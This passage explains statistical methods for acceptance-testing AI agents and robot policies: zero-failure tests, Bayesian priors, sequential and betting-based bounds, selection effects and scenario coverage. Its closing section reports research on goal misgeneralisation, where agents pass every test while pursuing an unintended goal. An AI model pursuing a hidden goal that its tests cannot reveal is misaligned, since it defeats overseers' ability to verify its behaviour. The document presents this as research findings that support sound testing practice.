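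Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, obtained the same result for software that runs continuously. With no prior knowledge, a failure-free period gives a 50:50 chance of another at least as long. Some of the aircraft and industrial plant computers they considered had to fail less than once in a billion hours. A tester who wanted even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours first. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian method because it gives the probability of the event people care about, while a confidence bound only limits a parameter.

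### How much does the prior matter?

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian and classical bounds almost coincide. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the Bayesian version of the rule of three as 3/(n + 1), and Luko also found that the two methods converge quickly as the run gets longer. A tester who actually holds that prior can therefore say that *p* is below the bound with 95 per cent probability.

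Few testers would accept a uniform prior on reflection, because it gives even odds that the agent fails more than half of all scenarios. Statisticians have proposed other priors to express ignorance, but Winkler and colleagues show that these give very different results when a test has no failures. After ten passes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 24 per cent, depending on the prior.

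Rahrouh's way of writing the prior makes the reason easier to see. It expresses the prior as numbers of imaginary failures and passes that the tester adds to the real results. Suppose an agent has passed 20 scenarios and will face five more. With one imaginary failure and no imaginary passes, the chance that it passes all five is 80 per cent. With two imaginary failures the chance is 65 per cent, and with a tenth of an imaginary failure it is 98 per cent. Adding ten imaginary passes to the one imaginary failure raises the chance only from 80 to 86 per cent. A clean test supplies no real failures, so the imaginary ones have an outsized effect.

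Winkler and colleagues conclude that testers should use their prior knowledge. In their example, an established contrast dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients to receive a new dye has had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the risk of the old dye. When they instead use a prior centred on the old dye's risk, with 95 per cent of its probability below five times that risk, the bound falls to 0.11 per cent.

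That is sensible advice for a doctor choosing between two dyes, but I would be slower to follow it in an acceptance test, where the developer has to persuade a buyer who has reason to doubt. Rahrouh similarly would not normally rely on prior information alone to demonstrate high reliability. To use the record of earlier agents, the buyer must believe that the new one resembles them, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Learned policies can resemble each other poorly even when they are trained by the same procedure, as Tetteh and Fleming's ten driving agents were.

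A tester can also report the strength of the evidence and leave the prior to the reader. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is 15 times as likely to pass 299 consecutive scenarios as one with a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the reader thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, 299 passes raise the probability that the agent has the lower rate to 94 per cent. If nine in ten such agents have the higher rate, the same result raises that probability only to 62 per cent.

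Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this ratio to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from language models. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds shift about 14-fold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent. The same result shifts the odds only 1.3-fold in favour of 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent, because a model with either of these rates would quite often give no harmful answers to 520 prompts.

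### Good agents often fail

The test lengths calculated so far protect the buyer from a bad agent, but they can also make a good agent likely to fail. An agent with p = 0.1 per cent is ten times better than a 1 per cent target requires, but it passes a 299-scenario test only 74 per cent of the time. An agent with p = 0.5 per cent, which also meets the target, passes only 22 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, an agent needs a failure probability of about 0.017 per cent, or one failure in nearly 6,000 scenarios. That is 58 times better than the target, and the factor is about the same for any strict target at these levels of confidence.

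A requirement of "at most 1 per cent" permits some failures, so a single failure in 299 runs is quite compatible with an agent that meets it. Christensen and colleagues nevertheless treat any failure as proof that the program breaks its requirement. The ProbTest experiments could not reveal this problem, because every agent in them either had a failure rate near or above the limit, or failed so rarely that the published rate rounds to zero.

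A tester can reject fewer good agents by running more scenarios and allowing a few failures. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which GS and colleagues used in CORE-RL. After *k* failures in *n* scenarios, it is the value of *p* at which an agent would have a probability of exactly δ of failing *k* times or fewer:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* scenarios the agent fails. When k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. Software usually solves the equation using a beta distribution. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives this method for a lower bound on the success rate. The matching upper bound on the failure rate is the value below which a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution has 1 − δ of its probability.

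One failure in 299 scenarios raises the 95 per cent bound from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent, so the agent misses a 1 per cent target. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs 473 scenarios from the start. The exact binomial calculation gives these plans, all of which keep the chance of accepting an agent at or above the 1 per cent target to at most 5 per cent:

| Failures allowed | Scenarios | Chance that an agent with p = 0.1% passes | Failure probability that gives a 95% chance of passing |
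|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.017% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 0.075% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 0.36% |

Allowing one failure instead of none requires 58 per cent more scenarios and cuts the rejection rate for the good agent from 26 to 8 per cent. Allowing further failures helps less for each scenario added. With ten allowed failures, an agent only has to be about three times better than the target to pass reliably.

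The buyer's protection doesn't weaken as the number of allowed failures grows. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing AI agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, proves the corresponding limit on false acceptance for a threshold on the pass rate. Clopper–Pearson bounds are also conservative, so the true error rate is often below the stated one. However, the guarantee requires the tester to choose both the number of scenarios and the number of allowed failures before the test starts. Planning for 299 scenarios, then extending the test to 473 after seeing a failure, raises the chance of false acceptance.

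Some buyers will still insist on zero failures. If a failure means a robot ran into a person, few would accept the robot even if it passed the other 472 scenarios. Rahrouh assumes zero failures for this kind of system because a failure would lead to a redesign, after which testing may have to start again. A zero-failure rule also requires the fewest scenarios to reach a given bound, provided the agent is good enough to pass.

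### How many scenarios are enough?

An agent that just meets a target failure rate of 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 episodes, so the target has to be based on how much the agent will be used.

Suppose a buyer will run the agent for *M* episodes and accepts at most a probability *r* of any failure among them. An agent exactly at the target completes all *M* episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p*)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − r gives

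p* = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/M)

For 10,000 episodes and a 10 per cent chance of any failure, p* is about 0.00001, or one failure in 95,000 episodes. At 95 per cent confidence, the zero-failure formula requires about 284,000 clean scenarios. A physical robot that needed one minute per scenario would have to run continuously for more than six months.

Combining the two formulas removes p* altogether and leaves a simple ratio:

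n / M = ln δ / ln(1 − r)

| Acceptable chance of any failure in deployment | Test scenarios per deployed episode, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The test has to be longer than the deployment it is meant to cover, usually many times longer. That is practical for an agent that will do a job a few dozen times, or for one that can be tested in a fast, accurate simulator. It is impractical for a fleet of delivery robots if the only evidence is failure-free runs on real streets.

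The Bayesian calculation requires less than a third as many passes as the classical one. With a uniform prior, about 90,000 passes give a 90 per cent chance that the next 10,000 episodes will all be clean. The classical figure is higher because it keeps the risk within 10 per cent even if the agent is as bad as the upper bound allows, while the Bayesian calculation averages over all the failure probabilities that remain possible, most of which are lower. After 284,000 passes, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of any failure in the next 10,000 episodes is 3.4 per cent. A buyer who is willing to defend the uniform prior can use the 90,000 figure, but should not describe the result as a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk.

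When the buyer does not know how many episodes lie ahead, planning for the average number is the cautious choice under the Bayesian method, as Rahrouh proves. If exactly five episodes lie ahead, a system needs 95 passes to have a 95 per cent chance of completing them all without failure, under a prior of one imaginary failure. If there is instead a 90 per cent chance of no episodes and a 10 per cent chance of 50, the average is still five, but 50 passes are enough.

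Kaur bases the length of the test on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe. A test with no failures then has to shift the odds 100-fold towards the system being safe. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent to that standard takes 915 trials, and distinguishing 0.01 per cent from 0.005 per cent takes 92,097. This method makes the regulator state openly how bad it considers each mistake, but the number of trials also depends on which two failure rates it compares.

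*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three estimates makes the result too pessimistic, so buyers who deploy several agents should be careful about adding the bounds together. Suppose a robot uses one policy to drive and another to move its arm, and each passes 299 independent scenarios. Adding the two bounds gives 2 per cent. But if the two failure probabilities added up to 1 per cent, the chance of both policies passing every scenario would be below 5 per cent. The two clean runs therefore support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the total, and a buyer who assumes 2 per cent may pay for unnecessary testing.

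By the same ratio, a short test can justify only a few deployed episodes. After 299 scenarios without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any failure in ten deployed episodes is at most 10 per cent.

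## What changes if testing restarts, stops early or picks the best agent?

A clean run of 299 scenarios supports a failure rate of at most 1 per cent only if the tester chose one agent and fixed the 299 scenarios in advance. If the tester restarts after a failure, extends the test, or tries several agents and reports the one that passed, bad agents get extra chances to pass, so the same clean run is weaker evidence.

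### Restarting after a failure

In an open-ended run test, a failure only sets the count back to zero. Suppose an agent fails 1 per cent of scenarios and needs 299 passes in a row. Each time it starts a new count, it has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 299, so on average it fails 19 times before it succeeds. An agent that fails once in 100 scenarios takes about 1,919 scenarios to fail that often, which is the average length of the test. For a required run of *m*, the general formula is

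expected length = (1 − (1 − p)^m) / (p × (1 − p)^m)

Removing the *p* from the denominator gives the average number of failures before the run is complete. The number of failures follows a geometric distribution. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (Valentini, Forlivesi and Chiani, 2026) analyses quantum computers that repeat an error check until it gives the same result several times in a row, and the number of failures there follows the same type of distribution.

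| Failure probability | Chance of passing a zero-failure test of 299 scenarios | Average length of an open-ended test for a run of 299 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 349 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 695 |
| 1% | 5% | 1,919 |
| 2% | 0.2% | about 21,000 |
| 5% | 0.00002% | about 92 million |

Every agent in the table eventually passes the open-ended test. On a simulator that runs 100 episodes a second, the agent that fails 2 per cent of the time would pass in about three and a half minutes.

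When testing restarts after each failure, a cap on the total number of scenarios must be low to make an unreliable agent much less likely to pass. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 20 per cent chance of passing 299 scenarios in a row within 598 scenarios, 37 per cent within 1,000 and 94 per cent within 5,000.

The buyer can undo most of the harm by asking for the results of every scenario. Nineteen failures in 1,919 scenarios suggest a failure rate of about 1 per cent, even if the agent passed the last 299. Viveros and Balakrishnan showed in 1993 how to estimate a machine's reliability from the results of such a test.

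### Is the consecutive rule strict?

Kuang and Leung (2019), in *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Effective Policy Adoption and Validation*, recommend an open-ended run test for mission-critical systems. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to put a new aircraft model into service. They compare stopping after *m* consecutive successes with stopping after *m* successes in total, and call the consecutive rule stringent because it takes more trials.

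They repeated each simulated test 100,000 times and found average lengths within 1 per cent of the formula above. (The generating function printed just before their version of the formula contains an error, since its probabilities don't add up to 1, but the formula itself is correct.) These are their results for a required total or run of ten successes:

| Chance of failing each trial | Average trials for ten successes in total | Average trials for ten in a row |
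|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 19 |
| 25% | 13 | 67 |
| 40% | 17 | 413 |

The consecutive rule takes longer to accept bad agents, but it eventually accepts all of them, including one that fails 40 per cent of trials. A zero-failure test of ten trials would accept that agent only 0.6 per cent of the time.

Kuang and Leung partly address this by suggesting that the tester adopt a policy only if the average number of trials per required success is below some threshold. They don't say how to choose the threshold, and the average depends on the failure rate, which the tester doesn't know. The tester could instead apply the threshold to the observed length of the test. With a threshold of 2, a test that requires 299 successes in a row would end after at most 598 scenarios, and an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass 20 per cent of the time. Only a threshold that allows no failures would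 bring that chance of passing back to 5 per cent.

For mission-critical systems, they also recommend monitoring the policy after adoption and withdrawing it once it has failed a set number of times in total. This catches bad policies quickly, but it eventually removes good ones too. With a limit of three failures, a policy that fails 1 per cent of the time lasts 300 episodes on average, and one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time lasts 3,000. To avoid withdrawing the better policy, the operator would have to compare the number of failures with the number of episodes.

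### How engineers repaired the start-up test

Reliability engineers had the same problem with the start-up procedure that Hahn and Gage analysed in 1983. *Start-up demonstration tests with rejection of units upon observing d failures* (Balakrishnan and Chan, 2000) added the missing rejection rule, under which the tester rejects a machine that reaches a set number of failures before it completes the run. In 2005, Smith and Griffith gave a simpler way to calculate the test's properties and guidance on choosing the run length and failure limit.

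If the tester rejects at failure number *f*, the agent has *f* chances to complete the run, and it passes with probability

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^m)^f

With f = 1, this is the zero-failure test. If the tester keeps the run at 299 but rejects only at the second failure, the chance of accepting an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time rises from 5 to 10 per cent. Rejecting at the fifth failure raises it to 22 per cent. The tester has to require a longer run to bring it back to 5 per cent:

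| Reject at failure number | Run required | Chance that an agent with p = 0.1% passes | Average length of the test for that agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 74% | 259 |
| 2 | 366 | 91% | 401 |
| 3 | 406 | 96% | 482 |
| 5 | 457 | 99% | 576 |

The repaired test is a reasonable alternative to a test with a fixed number of scenarios and a few allowed failures. A fixed test that allows one failure needs 473 scenarios and passes the good agent 92 per cent of the time. The run-based test that rejects at the second failure passes that agent almost as often, and it needs fewer scenarios on average because most good agents complete the run of 366 at the first attempt.

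*Some binary start-up demonstration tests and associated inferential methods* (Balakrishnan, Koutras and Milienos, 2013) lists many later variants, some of which suit AI agents poorly. One variant rejects a machine only after several consecutive failures, which makes sense for a generator that has stopped working. But an agent whose failures are rare and scattered will seldom fail twice in a row. If it fails 1 per cent of the time, it has an 84 per cent chance of passing 299 scenarios in a row before it fails two in a row. The procedure in *Two-Stage Start-Up Demonstration Testing* is more cautious, since it lets the tester set a stricter requirement for acceptance once the machine has failed a certain number of times.

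### Picking the agent that passed

Trying several agents has much the same effect as giving one agent several attempts. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents, each of which fails 1 per cent of scenarios, and puts each through its own 299-scenario test. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)^20 = 64%

A buyer who sees only the successful test cannot tell from its record whether the agent was one of 20 or the only one the developer trained. The 20 agents could all come from one project, either trained with different random seeds or saved at different points in a single training run.

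Selection can make a certificate more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose 19 of the 20 agents are bad, failing 1 per cent of the time, and one is good, failing 0.1 per cent of the time. An average of 0.94 bad agents and 0.74 good agents will pass, so more than half of the passes go to bad agents.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction from the CORE-RL tests, which divides δ by the number of agents. With δ = 5 per cent and 20 agents, each agent is tested at δ = 0.25 per cent, which raises the test from 299 to 597 scenarios. In the mixed group, passes by the good agent would then outnumber passes by bad ones by about 12 to one. The correction remains valid even if all the agents face the same scenarios and tend to fail on the same ones. The test grows slowly with the number of agents, reaching only 986 scenarios for 1,000 agents. To apply the correction, the buyer needs an honest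 count of the agents that the developer tried.

It usually takes less testing to choose the agent first and then test only that one on new scenarios. The developer can compare the 20 agents in any way, and the winner still needs to pass only 299 scenarios without a failure, provided none of those scenarios influenced the choice. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps this way in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. They had language-model agents write control programs for simulated robot arms and revise them after seeing how the programs failed. In their comparison of models, each version ran on four training scenarios, five validation scenarios and ten held-out ones. They picked the version with the best validation score and reported its success on the held-out scenarios. They wanted to measure average success, and an acceptance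 test would need far more than ten held-out scenarios.

Choosing a test's settings after seeing its results is also a form of selection. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) proposes choosing a classifier's operating point after the test, but acknowledges that this could make the classifier look more reliable than it would if the operating point were fixed beforehand. Raising an agent's cost budget until every scenario counts as a pass could have the same effect.

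### Retraining the agent and testing it again

A developer will normally try to fix an agent that fails. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies this situation for conventional programs. Buyers of safety-critical software commonly demand that developers remove every known fault, so a failure during testing leads to a repair, and the tester then has to decide how much more testing to do.

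Littlewood and Wright proposed Bayesian stopping rules. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) single out the more conservative kind, under which testing continues until a further batch of tests is likely enough to have no failures.

Repeating the original test after a repair may not be enough, as a simpler calculation shows. Suppose the tester starts with a uniform prior, wants to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and assumes that the repair made no difference. After one failure, the agent needs 472 scenarios in total, including those before the failure. If it failed at scenario 20, the repaired version must pass another 452, so a fresh run of 299 would be too short. If it failed at scenario 250, another 222 are enough, and a fresh run of 299 would be longer than necessary.

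This calculation may be too generous to a learned policy. Retraining can change the policy's behaviour in scenarios it used to pass, so the old passes may no longer apply. A stricter tester would discard them and treat each retrained version as a new agent, which brings back the selection problem. The tester can't divide δ by the number of versions, because nobody knows that number in advance.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method that divides δ, the allowed chance of ever accepting a bad version, into smaller shares for each successive attempt. Attempt number *k* gets δ / (k(k + 1)), so the first three attempts get a half, a sixth and a twelfth of δ, and the total never exceeds δ. For a zero-failure test with δ = 5 per cent and a target failure rate of 1 per cent, the first version needs 368 clean scenarios, the second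 477, the third 546 and the tenth 766. The chance of ever accepting a version that fails more than 1 per cent of the time stays below 5 per cent, however many versions the developer tests.

These figures assume new scenarios for each attempt. If the developer learns which of 299 layouts the agent failed, trains it on those and repeats the same test, the agent may have memorised them.

A tester who can't get new scenarios should reveal only whether each version passed. Until a version passes, the developer is told only "failed", whichever scenarios caused the failure, and so can't tailor the next version to them. Dividing δ among the attempts then still limits false acceptance. Tangri and Calliess set a stricter condition for reusing their own data. Developers may not use the data, or even the outcomes of earlier tests on it, to train or choose the next candidate.

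### Extending a test, or stopping it early

A tester can safely stop a zero-failure test at the first failure, because the agent has already failed the test. But the tester cannot safely keep extending the test until the result is good enough.

Suppose a tester plans 299 scenarios, but extends the test to 473 if the agent fails once and to 628 if it fails twice. An agent with a 1 per cent failure rate then has a 9.3 per cent chance of passing, compared with 5 per cent under any one of these plans fixed in advance. If the tester could extend the test without limit, recalculating an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every scenario, that agent would be certain to pass eventually.

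Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that lets the tester check the results continually from the start. The tester chooses a good failure rate and a bad one, and after each scenario calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at the good rate than at the bad one. This likelihood ratio starts at 1. If the good rate is 0.1 per cent and the bad rate is 1 per cent, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10.

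To keep both errors near 5 per cent, the tester accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise, the test continues. This leads to simple rules:

| Failures so far | Accept once the agent has passed | Reject if the latest failure came after no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 scenarios | – |
| 1 | 580 scenarios | never |
| 2 | 835 scenarios | 183 passes |
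| 3 | 1,089 scenarios | 437 passes |

After one failure, the agent needs about 254 extra passes, and two early failures end the test. Wald's limits are approximate, and in this example the test accepts the bad agent about 5.1 per cent of the time and rejects the good one a little over 2 per cent of the time.

The main advantage of stopping early is a shorter test. An agent that fails 0.1 per cent of the time needs about 415 scenarios on average, while the shortest fixed test that keeps both error rates within 5 per cent takes 628. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer scenarios on average at the two named failure rates. The proof doesn't cover agents between those rates. One that fails about 0.4 per cent of the time could easily pass or fail, and a single test may take much longer than the average.

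### Bounds that allow continual checking

Statisticians have since developed bounds that remain valid however often the tester looks at the results, which they call anytime-valid. Tangri and Calliess use a version based on betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that an agent fails at least 1 per cent of scenarios. The gambler gains a little after each pass and loses more after each failure:

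new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y))

Here *m* is the failure rate in the claim, 1 per cent in this example, and *Y* is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The gambler chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the next result. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the capital after every scenario and accept the agent as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of false acceptance.

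The size of the bet determines how the test treats failures:

| Capital left after a failure | Passes needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| One tenth | 332 | 586 | 840 |
| One half | 595 | 733 | 870 |

If the gambler stakes all the capital on each scenario, one failure loses everything, so the test is the same as the zero-failure test. Holding back a tenth of the capital each time gives almost the same acceptance rule as the example of Wald's test, because the capital then equals the likelihood ratio. With smaller bets, a perfect agent must pass more scenarios, but more capital remains after a failure. A tester who expects occasional failures can reduce the bet, even partway through, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

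A Bayesian tester would see less need for any of this, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the same results whatever the tester's reason for stopping. Morton and colleagues apply that approach to testing self-driving cars. In their method, the manufacturer updates its estimate of how often hazardous events occur and decides each quarter how much further to drive. It stops testing once the rate is sufficiently likely to be below the regulator's limit.

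A 95 per cent Bayesian interval need not contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. With a uniform prior and a target failure rate of 1 per cent, the Bayesian tester accepts after 298 scenarios with no failures, 472 with one or 627 with two. These stopping points are almost the same as those of the tester who kept extending the test, so an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time again has about a 9 per cent chance of passing by 627 scenarios. A buyer who shares the prior has no reason to object, but one who wants protection from a bad agent whatever its maker believes should ask for an anytime-valid bound.

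### Approving robots as they are retrained

Tangri and Calliess developed the Dejavu method for a robot that works safely in the real world while its developer trains possible replacements for its policy in a simulator. Testing a replacement on the robot might be unsafe, so Dejavu estimates the replacement's average cost from recordings of the current policy.

Dejavu estimates the replacement policy's cost by weighting recordings of the current policy. If the replacement would have been twice as likely as the current policy to take a recorded action, that step doubles the recording's weight. These factors multiply from step to step, so the weights can become extreme when the two policies differ. If the replacement were 1.1 times as likely to take each of 50 recorded actions, the recording would have a weight of 117. Dejavu therefore works best when the replacement stays close to the current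 policy. Its guarantee assumes a known upper limit on the weights, and if some recordings exceed that limit, the estimated cost may be too low.

The tester can check the bound as new recordings arrive and approve the replacement once the bound falls below the cost limit. The method divides its permitted error among successive replacements, but when one passes its test, its share carries over to the next. This is valid because approving a safe replacement uses none of the permitted error, and once an unsafe one is approved, the guarantee that every deployed policy is safe has already failed.

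The experiments used three simulated tasks, including one with hazards like those facing the floor robot. A second program, altered to look safer than the first, served as an inaccurate simulator. The settings allowed at most a 10 per cent chance that any deployed policy would exceed the cost limit. Across 20 training runs per task, Dejavu kept to this limit and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method that fixes the amount of data in advance was also safe but barely improved on the starting policy. A method that trained directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward, but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

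Dejavu limits only the average cost, not the cost of each episode, but Tangri and Calliess prove that their way of sharing out the error works with any anytime-valid test. A developer could therefore combine it with the betting test for pass/fail verdicts, but would have to run each replacement directly.

### Comparing two robots with fewer trials

Betting can also shorten comparisons between agents. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, a method that involves running two robot policies side by side and betting that the new one is better. The capital grows when the new policy scores higher and shrinks when it scores lower. At the 5 per cent error level, the comparison stops when the capital reaches 20 or the trials run out.

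They applied it to recorded trials of robot arms, to see whether a policy with broad prior training outperformed one trained from scratch on a single task. There were five tasks in simulation and five on physical robots. The totals count both policies, and include the full number of trials for any task on which N-SCORE reached no decision:

| | Trials in the fixed-size comparison | N-SCORE, success or failure only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
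|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 388 | 286 |

When trials were scored only as success or failure, N-SCORE needed about a quarter fewer of them. An older sequential method designed for such results saved slightly more, 36 per cent in simulation. Scoring each robot on how many parts of the task it completed raised N-SCORE's savings to 70 per cent in simulation and 43 per cent on physical robots. An existing betting method saved 48 per cent on the physical robots, slightly more than N-SCORE, so most of the improvement there came from the more detailed scores.

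Partial credit also changes the comparison from how often each policy finishes the task to how much progress it makes on average. In an apple-cutting task, a test using partial credit found a difference between the two policies after 29 trials each, while a test using only success or failure found none in 50. The new policy made more progress on average, but the trials did not show that it finished the task more often.

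A developer could use a method like this to choose which agent to submit for acceptance, but both agents may be unsafe, so the winner would still have to pass a test against a fixed safety target. Choosing among more than two agents requires a correction for the number of comparisons, and Snyder and colleagues applied one when they ranked four policies. They stress that the guarantees depend crucially on the trials being independent and drawn from the same distribution, which early stopping does not ensure.

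## Which randomised environments should the agent face?

An agent has a different failure probability for each scenario distribution, because *p* is an average over the scenarios that the tester draws:

p = Σ q(s) × f(s)

Here q(s) is the share of scenarios of kind *s*, and f(s) is the chance that the agent fails one of them. Suppose the floor robot fails whenever a hazard lies right beside its starting position, and never otherwise. If one test layout in 100 has such a hazard, *p* is 1 per cent. In a warehouse where one layout in five has one, the same robot fails 20 per cent of the time.

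The tester therefore needs to know how two distributions differ before a pass under one implies anything exact about the other. If no kind of scenario is more than *W* times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most *W* times *p*, the failure rate in the test. For the warehouse *W* is 20, so a clean run of 299 scenarios, which bounds *p* at 1 per cent, bounds the warehouse failure rate at 20 per cent. If the warehouse contains situations that the test could never produce, *W* has no limit and the pass gives no bound.

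### Ways to vary a scenario

Testers have several ways to generate scenarios, and each has its own blind spots:

| Method | What it varies | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural layouts | Positions of walls, hazards and goals | Anything the generator has no rule for |
| Randomised physics | Mass, friction, gravity | Effects that the simulator doesn't model |
| Sensor and action noise | Small errors at each step | Lasting faults, such as a miscalibrated sensor |
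| Other agents' behaviour | Opponents, traffic, people | People who act unlike any of the programmed agents |
| Recorded real situations | Whatever the recorder captured | Rare events, and other people's reactions to the agent |

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MiniHack, a tool that builds game levels from short written descriptions. One sample description draws two rivers of lava, water or ice and places two monsters at random. It can produce an enormous number of levels, but none has more than two rivers.

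Varying one thing at a time can also miss the hardest cases. In the laser-tag and car-racing games that Samvelyan studied, an agent's performance depended on the combination of layout and opponent. Pairing the layout that was hardest on average with the opponent that was hardest on average did not give the hardest combination. A tester who varies the layout with one fixed opponent, then the opponent on one fixed layout, would leave most combinations untested.

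### Training environments and test scenarios

The number of training environments affects how well the agent performs, and the number of test scenarios affects how accurately the tester can measure that performance. An agent trained on ten layouts and tested on 10,000 new ones will probably perform poorly, but the tester will know its failure rate precisely. Even a long clean run on the agent's own training layouts puts no bound on *p*.

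In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids, each with one goal and one square of lava. Stepping on the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. They tested the agents, with no further learning, on unseen grids from the same distribution. Agents that were perfect on their training grids still walked into lava on some of the new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids.

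Kenton and colleagues reduced these catastrophes by combining nine separately trained networks and by adding a classifier that blocked dangerous moves. Combining networks did not help significantly in a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, where a jump can commit the agent to landing in lava a few steps later. The networks were small and trained with 2019 methods, and Kenton and colleagues cite other work in which 10,000 training grids were enough for perfect generalisation.

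### Self-play driving agents

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with more varied training. The simulator recreates nine-second traffic scenes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, recorded on real roads. In each scene, up to 64 vehicles must each reach the place where its recorded driver ended up. One policy controls them all and learns by driving among copies of itself (self-play).

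One study trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes and found no significant gap between training and test results from 10,000 scenes upwards. On 10,000 held-out scenes, 99.81 per cent of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road. These figures are averages over the vehicles in each scene. Some of those vehicles start almost at their goals, and leaving them out lowers the success rate on the training scenes from 99.84 to 99.40 per cent.

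In a consecutive-scenario test, each scene would pass or fail as a whole. At least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal in 896 of the 10,000 test scenes. At that rate, the policy would pass 10 scenes in a row 39 per cent of the time and 50 in a row less than 1 per cent. A buyer who wanted to put the policy in a single car would need a third figure, the failure rate per scene for one vehicle that has to drive somewhere.

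The policy did much worse in situations that were rare in its training data. Fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles in that data had to turn round or reverse, and most of those that reversed were leaving a parking space. Cornelisse and colleagues moved the goals behind the vehicles in 13 test scenes with 27 vehicles. The share of vehicles that reached their goals fell from 100 to 53.5 per cent, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10 per cent. Roundabouts, which are also rare in the data, made up 15 per cent of the scenes with the highest collision rates.

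After 15 minutes of extra training on the 13 altered scenes, every vehicle reached its goal in those same scenes. To find out whether the policy had learned to turn round in general, a tester would need new scenes with goals behind the vehicles.

The simulator also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and the policy never encounters drivers unlike itself. These omissions matter less for the policy's intended use, simulating the other traffic in tests of self-driving cars. Even for that use, Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that it crashes about once every 10 kilometres.

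### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can pass every test scenario while pursuing a goal its designer didn't intend, if that goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour in all of them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In an ordinary failure to generalise, the agent loses its skills and does nothing sensible. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm.

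Langosco and colleagues trained agents on generated CoinRun levels that varied in other ways but always had the coin at the far right. The agents learned to get past the obstacles and reach the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

In a maze experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so a test with only yellow lines could not have shown which one it had learned.

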